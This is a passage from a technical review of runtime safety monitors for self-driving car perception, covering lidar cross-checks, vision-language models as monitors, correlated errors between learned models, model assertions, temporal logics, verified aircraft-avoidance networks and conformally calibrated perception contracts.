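None of the tests above measured *r*. If joint misses happen once in a million encounters with objects, observing even one would probably take around a million encounters, across the full range of weather the car is meant to operate in. The Waymo test had 7,565, all in clear weather.

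### What geometry can't check

A lidar can reveal that the network has missed an object or put it in the wrong place. It is little help if the network reads a speed limit of 30 as 80, because both signs are discs of the same size on the same kind of pole. Red and green traffic lights also have the same shape. In these cases the network has found the object and measured its position correctly, so comparing positions raises no alarm.

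Arguably, this hardly matters, because most of the worst errors are missed obstacles. Bansal and colleagues looked at four fatal crashes of cars under automated control with public investigation reports. In three of them, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. The fourth was the Tempe crash, where the software measured the woman's position but kept changing her label. A rule that stops the car for any solid object in its path addresses all four crashes.

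The reply is good within limits, and it narrows the claim by Ferreira and colleagues that redundant sources are hard to find and safety properties hard to state. To check whether something is on the road, engineers have a second source that needs no machine learning, and they can write the property in one line. However, four crashes are a small sample, and they come from cars that hit things. Errors with signs and signals lead to other kinds of accident, such as a collision with cross traffic after a car runs a red light. An obstacle check may eventually make the car brake for cross traffic, but the guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away.

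The obstacle check has the same problem as the pedestrian brake once objects can move. The simulated car needs 2.4 seconds to stop from 17.7 metres per second, and a person walking as fast as the woman in Tempe covers 4 metres in that time. To protect people who might step into the road, a monitor without labels would have to brake for everything within 4 metres of the car's path, including lampposts and parked cars.

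## Checking one learned model with another

Lidar can confirm that a speed sign is beside the road, but not the number on it. To check the number, a monitor needs a second way to interpret the image. Ferreira and colleagues noted in 2021 that this usually takes machine learning, so one option is to use a second learned model.

In 2021, the second model would probably have been another network trained on similar pictures. Engineers can now use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers questions about a picture in words. Developers train these models on huge general collections of images and text, so a monitor built on one may have information about trucks, billboards and fire hoses that a sign classifier lacks.

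### Right label, wrong meaning

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023), an early work on language models as monitors, deals with semantic anomalies, in which an unusual combination of familiar objects misleads the system. For example, some Tesla cars switched off their automated driving because of a truck carrying disconnected traffic lights, and others braked suddenly for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The cars arguably labeled these objects correctly, since the truck was carrying traffic lights and the billboard did show a stop sign.

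Their monitor takes an image from the car's camera twice a second. An object detector called OWL-ViT compares the image with a long list of phrases, such as a type of vehicle "near the road", and outputs the ones that match. A program then prompts a language model, text-davinci-003, with this scene description and instructions to reason step by step about whether anything in the scene could cause unsafe or unexpected driving. If the answer is yes, the monitor raises an alarm.

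Elhafsi and colleagues tested the monitor in the CARLA driving simulator against two older monitors. One, SCOD, estimates how uncertain an object detector's output is. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an image's internal features are from those of ordinary drives. The researchers also tested how well each monitor detected plain mistakes by the object detector, such as a wrong label.

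| Monitor | Semantic anomalies detected | False alarms | Detector errors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

The 92% detection rate somewhat overstates the monitor's performance. An anomaly counted as detected if the monitor raised an alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view, whereas false alarms were counted per image. The false alarm rate was 12% in the runs with anomalies. A monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would detect almost half of the anomalies that stayed in view for five images.

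The result for detector errors is more relevant to the missed pedestrian. A monitor that raised alarms at random in 42% of images would detect about 42% of the errors, so the language model did much worse than chance. Its only input was the text, and a description that leaves out a pedestrian reads like a description of an empty road.

The scene descriptions also caused most of the monitor's mistakes on semantic anomalies. In one image, OWL-ViT described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When the researchers supplied perfect descriptions from the simulator, the monitor detected every anomaly, with 8% false alarms. In its driving tests, a follow-up, *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), also needed perfect descriptions to overcome the object detector's errors.

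### Monitors that work from the image

Newer monitors give the image directly to a vision-language model. The monitor in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope et al., 2026) also checks what the car did, because a strange scene isn't an error in itself. For example, a car that drives past a stop sign pictured on a billboard is doing the right thing.

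The vision-language model receives 2.5 seconds of video that end before the car's decisive action, and it outputs what a driver should do: continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then uses a fixed table to compare this answer with the car's actual movement. If the answer is "stop", for example, the check passes only if the car stopped or waited. So engineers still write a rule, and the model supplies the information the rule needs, which for the school bus rule would be whether the bus has its signals on.

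Hiding the outcome can make a model less accurate. One of the eight models compared named the right action in 22 of 72 clips when it was given only the early part, and in 39 when it was given the whole clip, probably because its answers depended partly on what the car had done.

The main test used 235 computer-generated clips, 110 of which showed the wrong action. The monitor detected 85 of the 110 and raised 15 false alarms on the other 125. As a baseline, the same model assessed each clip in a single step, without the table or the car's measured movement. It detected 59 of the 110 and raised 9 false alarms.

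A variant of the monitor with almost the same overall score detected 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the lane. Ignoring a real hazard is usually more dangerous. The variant also took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, long enough for a car travelling at 15 metres per second to cover about 700 metres.

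Smaller models are much faster. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, cut the time to about half a second with a compressed 7-billion-parameter model, which is fast enough to run once or twice a second beside the main driving software. But with a different compression method, the share of anomalies it detected fell to 10.6%. A slow monitor may still be useful when the car is stopped. A Waymo car that has stopped for a school bus can wait a few seconds for a second model to check its decision, but in Tempe only 5.6 seconds passed between first detection and impact.

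In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor can predict collisions. They drew the car's planned path onto the camera image and asked a vision-language model whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision in the simulator. The two models they tried, Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B, rarely answered "unsafe".

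To correct this, Marques and colleagues used conformal prediction, a method that sets an alarm threshold from labelled examples. In its simplest form, engineers collect *n* unsafe examples and calculate how strongly the model favoured "safe" in each. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and use as the threshold the score at position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the share of unsafe paths they are willing to miss and the brackets mean "round up". With 856 unsafe examples and α = 0.1, *k* is 772. The monitor raises an alarm for every new path with a score up to the threshold. If new unsafe paths come from the same distribution as the examples, it will detect at least 90% of them on average. The full method also adjusts the threshold to give more weight to scenes that resemble the current one.

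| Monitor | Unsafe paths detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, direct answer | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Cosmos, direct answer | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

About three in four of the calibrated Qwen monitor's alarms were false, even though 16% of the test images showed an unsafe path. Unsafe paths are much rarer on real roads, so nearly all the alarms there would be false. The guarantee also doesn't strictly apply to this test, because successive video frames resemble each other and the test scenarios differed from the calibration scenarios.

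*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the missed pedestrian. It checks the object detector YOLOv8 with DINO, a general-purpose image network trained on unlabelled pictures, rather than with a language model. The monitor turns each network's internal values into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. The researchers trained it on labelled images so that the angle is small when YOLOv8 has found everyone in the picture and large when it has missed someone.

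On everyday photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. Among the images the monitor accepted, YOLOv8 found 84.5%, at a false alarm rate of 5%. A monitor that used only DINO's values reached 69.1%, so much of the benefit comes from combining the two networks. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised the share found only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six kinds of unfamiliar image, including cartoons and tattoos, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which contradicts its own results. Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay, but they expect running both networks to add significantly to the computing time.

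These results support part of the case for a second model. It can use context that older monitors can't, and its training data can include things the car's own network has never encountered. Engineers also don't have to foresee trucks full of traffic lights and write a rule for them. But the more successful monitors needed preparation for their task. Marques and colleagues used about 25,000 labelled frames from the simulator to train and calibrate theirs, because the models' own answers carried too little information. Without the small classifier they trained on Qwen's internal values, the monitor raised false alarms on more than 95% of safe paths. Their monitor is therefore partly data-based and, as is usual for such monitors, depends on its training examples.

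### How often models err together

One approach to a similar problem in ordinary software is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote on the result. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of versions if their faults are independent. In practice, programmers with similar training misread the same parts of a specification. Later work found that several versions can still be more reliable than one, but the gain is smaller than it would be if their faults were independent.

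Learned models share errors too. The largest measurements come from language models that answer multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, and when they were more accurate.

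*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compares 17 vision-language models that answered questions about pictures, a task closer to a camera monitor's. Two models' results had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family, such as Qwen2.5, and 0.53 between families. The results are correlated partly because some questions are hard for every model, but a monitor has to work on hard pictures too.

Bugaud uses a standard formula to estimate what correlated votes are worth. If *n* models have a correlation of ρ, they count as roughly

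*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Five models with a correlation of 0.67 are worth about 1.4 votes, and adding more of the same family can never bring the total above 1.5. By a different method, Bugaud estimates that all 17 models together are worth between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters, depending on the set of questions. On one set, a weighted vote was right 86.7% of the time and the best single model 86.3%, although at least one model had the right answer far more often.

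Choosing a model from another developer may help less than Bugaud's figures suggest. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) covers language models that assess whether claims are true. It found that pairs of models from different families shared almost as many errors as pairs from the same family, with a difference of under one percentage point.

Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. *BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o describe each of 500 road images three times and then check every sentence against its other descriptions. GPT-4o accepted 59% of the wrong sentences, though there were few to test. Newer models also repeat their mistakes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.4, pictures of tangled paths and asked for a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both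 failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Random errors would almost never match, because there are so many possible sequences.

Shared training is one likely reason a learned monitor misses the errors of the network it checks. According to *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), errors in a general-purpose model carry over to the models that developers adapt from it. If a carmaker adapted both its perception network and its monitor from the same model, the two could inherit the same weakness even if different teams built them.

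General knowledge can also mislead a monitor. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports that vision-language models often describe an essential part of an object as visible after an editor has removed that part from the picture. Expectations about what normally belongs together help a monitor recognise that a stop sign on a billboard is only a picture, but they may also make it overlook a danger caused by something missing.

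None of these studies measured how often a car's perception network and its monitor fail on the same pedestrian. Multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for that measurement, so the exact correlations don't carry over to driving, but they make it a bad default to assume that two models fail independently. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) had already warned that engineers can't simply assume independence between neural networks, even when the networks use different sources of data.

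### What agreement is worth

Suppose that two models each answer the question "is there a pedestrian?" wrongly in 5% of images, and that the monitor raises an alarm whenever they disagree. The formula for joint misses in the previous section gives these results:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Models disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 0.28% |
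| 0.5 | 2.6% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 1.0% | 4.6% |

Before the check, each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. Agreement between the models lowers that chance in every row, so it is evidence that the answer is correct. This evidence is strong when the models' errors are independent, but negligible when the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The monitor in the last row would also look best in daily use, because it raises the fewest alarms. Half of the alarms in every row are false, because when the models disagree, the second is wrong as often as the first.

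Two models can both be wrong but give different answers, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separately measures how often both models fail and how often they then give the same wrong answer. If one network labels a pedestrian a cyclist and the other labels her a signpost, a monitor that compares their outputs can still detect the conflict. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two networks that are both wrong always agree, and the monitor accepts the error.

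Joint errors can become rarer even as the correlation between the models' errors rises. If both models improve until each is wrong in only 1% of images and their correlation rises to 0.7, they are both wrong in 0.7% of images, compared with 2.6% in the middle row. Better models could therefore make the system safer even if, as Kim and colleagues found, they resemble each other more. The monitor would contribute less to that improvement, because it would detect a smaller share of the remaining errors.

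Adding more models doesn't remove the limit. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) gives an example with two detectors and an image that contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. A voting rule can get at most two of the three objects right, and only one if it rejects the bicycle. A rule that accepts anything either detector finds will keep the bicycle, but it will also keep every false detection from either one.

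A model's reasoning and its decision can also agree when both are wrong. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor for driving models that output their reasoning in words along with a planned path. The monitor uses another model to score whether the reasoning fits the path. This can expose a car that plans to turn left after reasoning that it should go straight on. But if the driving model has missed a pedestrian, its reasoning and path may both ignore her and still fit each other.

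### What certification would need

To certify such a monitor, engineers would first have to define what counts as an error. A prompt such as "Does anything in this scene look dangerous?" doesn't define it, because two careful people could answer differently for the same picture. The table of actions that Adejumo and colleagues use is more precise, but someone still has to decide the right action for each scene. Marques and colleagues could label paths automatically because the simulator records collisions, but they point out that reliable labels are much harder to get for violations such as failing to yield.

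A model that checks another model must itself be tested before the car goes on the road. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* that the checking model can make things up too, and that adding a third model to check the second only moves the problem to the third. They propose testing each vision-language model against human labels for a fixed list of objects. Their test set has 1,000 images, all taken in Boston during the day, so it can't show how the models perform at night.

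Testing each model separately isn't enough to evaluate a monitor, because its value depends on how often both models fail together. As with a camera and a lidar, engineers would have to count joint failures on the same labelled scenes, and measuring rare ones takes a very large number of encounters. They would also have to test the exact version that runs in the car, because even a seemingly technical change can matter a lot, as Runwal and colleagues' result with the second compression method shows.

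Finally, the car needs a safe response when the second model's answer comes too late or the models disagree. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) proposes that a runtime monitor discard a language model's suggestions when it can't verify them and fall back on ordinary rules. In the case of the missed pedestrian, though, those rules lack the information the second model was meant to supply.

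Engineers could avoid some of these demands by letting the second model trigger braking but never cancel it. If the second model missed an error, the car would be no worse off than without a monitor, so the safety argument wouldn't have to rely on that model. The remaining risk would come from false alarms. The calibrated Qwen monitor would make the car brake for half of all safe paths, which would endanger the traffic behind it.

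## Writing safety rules about a detector's output

A second sensor or model adds cost and may share errors with the network it checks. Engineers can instead write rules about what the detector already outputs: boxes around objects, a label for each box, and the changes in both from frame to frame. These rules are inexpensive and find real errors.

### Objects that vanish and come back

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) calls these rules model assertions, after the checks programmers put into ordinary software. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious an apparent error is. A score of zero means the rule has found nothing wrong.

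Their main example was a detector trained on still photographs. When they ran it on video of a street at night, some cars dropped out of its output for a frame and then reappeared. Real cars don't do that, so at least some of the output had to be wrong.

To write the rule formally, let *d*(*t*) be 1 if the detector reports a certain object in frame *t* and 0 if it doesn't. A change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 is a transition. The rule allows at most one transition in any window of *T* seconds:

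Σ |*d*(*t* + 1) − *d*(*t*)| ≤ 1

The sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring frames in the window. One transition is acceptable because objects enter and leave the picture. Suppose the window covers five frames and the detector loses a car in the third. The values of *d* are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, the differences are 0, 1, 1, 0, and their sum is 2. This breaks the rule, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Kang and colleagues checked by hand 50 random cases that this rule had flagged. The detector had made a mistake in 96% of them, and the rest were errors in the step that matches boxes from one frame to the next. Their other rules, such as one that flags three heavily overlapping vehicles, had a precision of 88% to 100%, and none took more than 60 lines of code. The rules also found errors in boxes that had some of the detector's highest confidence scores. A monitor that looks for low confidence would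 accept these boxes.

A program can also use a rule of this kind to propose the right answer. If a car is missing from one frame, the program can place it by averaging its positions in the frames before and after. Kang and colleagues retrained the detector on 1,000 frames labeled this way, 750 of which had triggered the flicker rule. Its mean average precision, a standard detector score out of 100, rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without any new human labels. The detector dates from 2016, so current ones may gain less.

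The researchers checked only outputs that the rules had flagged, so their figures measure how many alarms were justified but not how many errors the rules missed.

### A pedestrian missed in every frame

The same five-frame window gives these results for other situations:

| Situation | *d* in frames 1 to 5 | Transitions | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector loses a car for one frame | 1 1 0 1 1 | 2 | broken |
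| The detector briefly reports a car that isn't there | 0 0 1 0 0 | 2 | broken |
| A car drives out of the picture | 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 | satisfied |
| The detector loses a pedestrian who is still there | 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 | satisfied |
| The detector finds a pedestrian in every frame | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | satisfied |
| The detector misses a pedestrian in every frame | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | satisfied |

The last two rows have the same number of transitions, so no choice of *T* can separate them. The rule measures whether the detector is consistent, and a detector that makes the same mistake in every frame is consistent. The simulated car that hit a cow probably failed this way.

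In practice the monitor wouldn't compute the last row, because its program gives an object an identifier only when a box first appears for it, and this pedestrian never gets a box. To write down the five zeros, someone would have to know already that she is there.

Cleverer rules about the detector's output don't help, because the detector outputs an empty list both when the road is empty and when it misses the only pedestrian on the road. A rule that uses only this output must give the same result in both cases, so if it accepts the output for every empty road, it also accepts the output whenever the detector misses a lone pedestrian.

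### Why "every pedestrian is detected" is not a usable rule

An engineer might try to state the requirement directly:

for every person *p* on the road at time *t*, the output at time *t* contains a box *b* with label(*b*) = pedestrian and *b* covers *p*

A program can check the rule "every pedestrian is detected" during testing, when the pictures are labelled. On the road, the monitor has the detector's boxes and their labels but no list of the people there. If the engineer uses the detector's own list instead, the rule becomes "every detected pedestrian is detected", which is always true.

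The other option is to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so that the monitor can make its own list. Nobody has done this because, as Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues explain in *CAMUS* (2020), there is no exact description of what a pedestrian looks like in all light and weather and from every camera angle.

In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Seshia, Desai and colleagues surveyed the kinds of property that researchers had written for neural networks and concluded that a formal specification is "very hard, if not impossible" to write for a task that imitates human perception.

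Several properties in their survey avoid the difficulty by comparing a network's outputs with each other. Robustness requires that a tiny change to the picture leave the label unchanged. Semantic invariance requires, for example, that a car detector give the same answer when the car in the picture is moved or enlarged. These tests are useful, but a network that labels every picture "background" passes both. They also require pairs of inputs, while a monitor observes only one drive. A monitor can create a pair by altering the current picture and running the network again, which Kang and colleagues list as another type of assertion, but it would still be checking only consistency.

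### Aircraft networks whose inputs have a meaning

Researchers have proved safety properties of some neural networks. The best-known are 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Researchers trained them as a possible replacement for the system's original lookup table, which took up more than 2 gigabytes. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

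Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft, the angle θ at which it lies, its heading ψ relative to the network's own aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

*Reluplex* (2017) describes a program that proves properties of such networks. One of them is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network doesn't advise "clear of conflict". The formal version is:

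If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, *v*(own) ≥ 980 and *v*(other) ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. The condition therefore covers an aircraft about 460 to 550 metres away, within three and a half degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the network's own aircraft.

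To prove the property, the program searches for five numbers that satisfy the condition and break the conclusion. Each of a network's 300 inner units either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Fixing which units do which reduces the network to linear equations that a standard method can solve. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try, so the program leaves most units undecided for as long as possible and splits the problem into cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. It found no counterexample to this property in any of the 42 networks tested, which took about eight hours in total. The search is complete, so this result covers every input in the range, including those nobody has simulated. The program did find a counterexample to another property, which concerns one network's advice after a weak left turn.

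Engineers could write the property because each input already has a meaning. "Straight ahead" is a range of θ, and nobody has to define an aircraft. Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out that these inputs bypass perception. If the sensors fail to detect the other aircraft, the network doesn't receive a correct ρ, and the proof gives no protection in that encounter.

Even a better prover needs to be given a property to prove. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the same method to verify convolutional networks, which are often used for images, and cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign of the method's promise for real-world networks. Proving that "every pedestrian is detected" would still require a list of the pedestrians, which is missing.

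Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose to get that list from a simulator. A simulator *g* takes a description *s* of a scene, including the number and positions of the pedestrians, and draws a picture *g*(*s*). If *f* is the network, the property becomes

for every scene description *s*: Φ(*s*, *f*(*g*(*s*)))

where Φ can state that the output contains every pedestrian listed in *s*. The researchers proved a property of this form for a toy version of a car's perception system. In this approach "pedestrian" means whatever the simulator draws when *s* contains one. If the simulator never draws a person carrying an umbrella, the proof doesn't cover such a person. The method also works only before the drive, because on a real road the car has a picture but no *s*.

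### Rules about boxes, labels and time

Engineers need a convenient language for writing rules about a detector's output, even if those rules can check only consistency. Signal temporal logic works with a fixed set of quantities, such as speed and distance, but the number of objects a detector reports can change from frame to frame. Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic in 2018 to describe the objects in a video, their labels and their scores. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues extended it to positions and shapes in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), and called the result Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic.

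One of their requirements is that a newly detected object must get a class within one second and then keep it until it disappears. Leaving out the first second, the core of the rule is

for every object *i* that appears in both frame *t* and frame *t* + 1: class(*i*, *t*) = class(*i*, *t* + 1)

In a short sequence from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, a detector labels someone a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the third. This breaks the rule, as the changing labels in Tempe would have. If the rule is too strict for a real detector, engineers can relax it to require the right class in, say, four frames out of five.

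The older logic can express this rule but not rules about space, such as that an object must not jump across the picture between frames, or that every three-dimensional box must contain at least one lidar point. The newer logic can express both kinds of rule. Checking rules in its full version takes a lot of computation, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a part that a program can check efficiently on recorded data. They also checked the human labels in public datasets as if a detector had produced them, and found inconsistencies. PerceMon, a tool that Balakrishnan and colleagues presented in 2021, monitors perception systems while they run.

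In these logics, class(*i*, *t*) means the label the detector gave object *i* at time *t*. If the detector labels a pedestrian a signpost in every frame, its output satisfies the rule that an object's label must stay constant. A rule about "every object" covers only the objects the detector found, so it doesn't check a pedestrian who was given no box.

The rule about lidar points uses outside information, but it only catches boxes with nothing in them, not people without boxes. The reverse rule, that every solid thing the lidar detects on the road must lie in a box, would catch the missed pedestrian. This is essentially the lidar check that Bansal and colleagues built. The logic lets engineers write that check precisely, but the lidar provides the information needed to detect the miss.

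Writing formulas takes training, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate requirements from plain English, as other researchers had already tried for simpler temporal logics. This would help engineers who know what they want but not how to write it, especially for long rules with several time limits. It wouldn't help the monitor catch a missed pedestrian. Even if the model translated "every pedestrian is detected" correctly, the monitor would have no list of the people on the road to compare with the detector's output. The model might also replace "person on the road" with "object in the detector's output" without the engineer noticing. The formula would then run but never raise an alarm about a miss, so an engineer would have to check what each variable refers to as well as whether the grammar is right.

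### Limits on how wrong perception may be

Seshia and colleagues recommend starting from a distance rule for the whole vehicle, like the one in the simulated emergency brake study, which two of them had worked on. It is difficult to work out from such a rule what the network has to do. They had derived conditions on the network's inputs from such a rule, but they describe these conditions as guidance on where to look for failures, not as a specification of the network.

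A perception contract limits how wrong the perception system may be. For each true state *x* of the car and its surroundings, the contract gives a set *M*(*x*) of acceptable outputs. The real output must always lie in *M*(*x*) in the stated range of weather and light, and the controller must keep the car safe whichever output from *M*(*x*) it receives. Engineers can analyse the second condition with established mathematics because it concerns braking and steering, but researchers have to test the first on data because it concerns the network.

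A monitor can't use the contract directly because it doesn't know *x*. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore turn it round. For an observed output *y*, they take

*M*⁻¹(*y*) = {*x* : *y* ∈ *M*(*x*)}

which is the set of all true states that could have led to that output. The controller then acts as if the riskiest state in the set were the true one. For example, suppose the camera network estimates the distance to the car ahead as 30 metres, and the set for this output contains distances from 21 to 34 metres. The controller brakes as if the distance were 21 metres.

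Miao and colleagues had a neural network learn these sets from about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs. They tested the method in the CARLA simulator on a car that uses two camera-based neural networks to follow another vehicle and stay in its lane. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering methods gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With the real networks, it completed only the nine in clear weather, and in the other 45 it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead.

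The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios safe. Completion times rose by only 2.8% on average, so it didn't achieve this by making the car crawl. The results depended heavily on which of the three steering methods was used. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one method, but only six with another.

In the 12 remaining failures, the true state at some point lay outside the learned set. On data the network was not trained on, the set contained the true state for 91.2% of observations, but the safety proof requires the set to contain it every time. If the car ahead in the example is really 15 metres away, the controller brakes as if it were 21 metres away, and the method cannot detect the difference. So the quantities in these rules have a clear physical meaning, but their values come from a learned estimate of how wrong another learned estimate may be.

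The method also handles wrong distances better than missed objects. Once the network has found an object, the error in its distance is easy to bound. If the network finds nothing, the road may be empty or there may be a pedestrian the network missed, so the set of possible states would have to include both. The controller would then act on the riskier state and brake on every empty road. This problem hardly arose in the tests because the car was following a vehicle.

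### Rules written with reference pictures

Two proposals from May 2026 keep temporal logic but replace the detector's labels. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lets engineers define a concept by supplying pictures of it.

Their monitor uses an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Training arranges the embeddings so that pictures of similar scenes usually end up close together. To define "the robot is near the obstacle", an engineer supplies one or more reference pictures of a robot near the obstacle. If *z*ₜ is the embedding of the current picture and *z*₁, *z*₂, … are those of the reference pictures, the statement counts as true when

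min(‖*z*ₜ − *z*₁‖, ‖*z*ₜ − *z*₂‖, …) ≤ ε

The current picture must be close enough to at least one reference picture. Engineers can combine such statements with "always", "eventually" and "until", as in other temporal logics. They don't need a new detector for every new concept.

In one example, the rule is that a robot's gripper must never grasp an object, and the reference pictures show the object not being held. The threshold ε is 0.409. In four successive frames, the distance is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the fourth exceeds the threshold, so the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm is correct, because the gripper has closed on the object in that frame.

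The monitor's output depends on ε, and Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways to choose it from labelled runs. One finds the best balance between false detections and misses. The other uses conformal prediction, the calibration method that Marques and colleagues used for their vision-language monitor. For each labelled run, it records the largest distance among the frames where the concept holds, which belongs to the hardest frame to recognise. It then picks ε from these distances by rank. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, the monitor has at least a 90% chance of recognising the concept in every frame where the concept holds in a new run from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

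That guarantee helps with some rules and harms others. For "the robot is never near the obstacle", a generous ε makes the monitor raise an alarm more readily, so it misses fewer violations. For "the gripper always holds the object", the same ε makes the monitor accept more readily that the gripper is holding something, so it misses more violations. An engineer who wants protection against missed errors has to supply pictures of the danger, not just of normal operation.

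In a simulated driving task with a simple car, the best-balanced threshold recognised 83% of the frames in which the car had reached its goal, and 87% of its detections were correct. The conformal threshold recognised 93% of these frames, and 79% of its detections were correct. For the zone around an obstacle, which matters more for safety, the conformal threshold recognised 92% of frames, and about 70% of its detections were correct.

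Kapoor and colleagues also used five recordings of real robot arms doing tasks with several steps. They scored each monitor by F1, which combines misses and false detections into one number between 0 and 1. Their monitor averaged 0.81, and Qwen2-VL-2B averaged 0.39. Qwen2-VL-2B is a small vision-language model from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how the method would do against current models. The monitor identified the correct order of steps in four of the five recordings. In the fifth, the embeddings of different steps were too close together.

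Each predicate gets its meaning from the reference pictures, the encoder and the threshold together. If the encoder places a street with a distant pedestrian in dark clothes next to pictures of empty streets, no threshold can catch the pedestrian without also raising alarms on empty streets. This seems a real risk when one embedding describes a whole picture and the person fills only a small part of it. If the monitor uses the car's existing encoder, it also inherits that encoder's blind spots. If it uses a different encoder, the monitor is a second learned model, and its value depends on how often the two models are wrong on the same pictures.

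### One calibration for a whole family of rules

In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) keep predicates that engineers can read, such as "the clearance in front is positive". Their network estimates the quantities in these predicates from images. They aim to train and calibrate it once, so that engineers can change the rules without retraining or recalibrating it.

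The rules cover a short period of recent time. A typical one requires that the clearance in front was positive throughout the last 16 steps, and its robustness is the smallest clearance in that period. An "eventually" rule requires only that the clearance was positive at least once, so its robustness is the largest clearance in the period.

Hoxha and colleagues combine seven quantities, five time windows and the operators "always" and "eventually" into 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 basic rules. For every picture sequence, the network predicts the robustness of all 70, and the researchers call these numbers the semantic basis. More complicated rules need no further learning, because the robustness of "A and B" is the smaller of the two values and that of "A or B" is the larger. If the network predicts 3.0 for front clearance and 2.2 for clearance on the left, the rule that requires both gets 2.2.

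The 70 numbers are also the minimum needed. An engineer may ask about any basic rule on its own, so any other set of numbers that works for the whole family must contain enough information to reconstruct all 70. Storing the seven quantities for each step in the longest window would take 119 numbers.

The predictions contain errors, so the monitor subtracts a safety margin *q*, again found by conformal prediction. If no basic value is too high by more than *q*, then no combination of them by "and" and "or" is either, so one calibration can cover every rule in the family. With *q* = 1.0, the combined rule in the example still has 1.2 left, and the monitor certifies it as safe. With *q* = 2.5, the result is negative, and the monitor reports that it is uncertain. In the experiments, the researchers computed a narrower margin for each rule from stored calibration errors, without running the network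 again.

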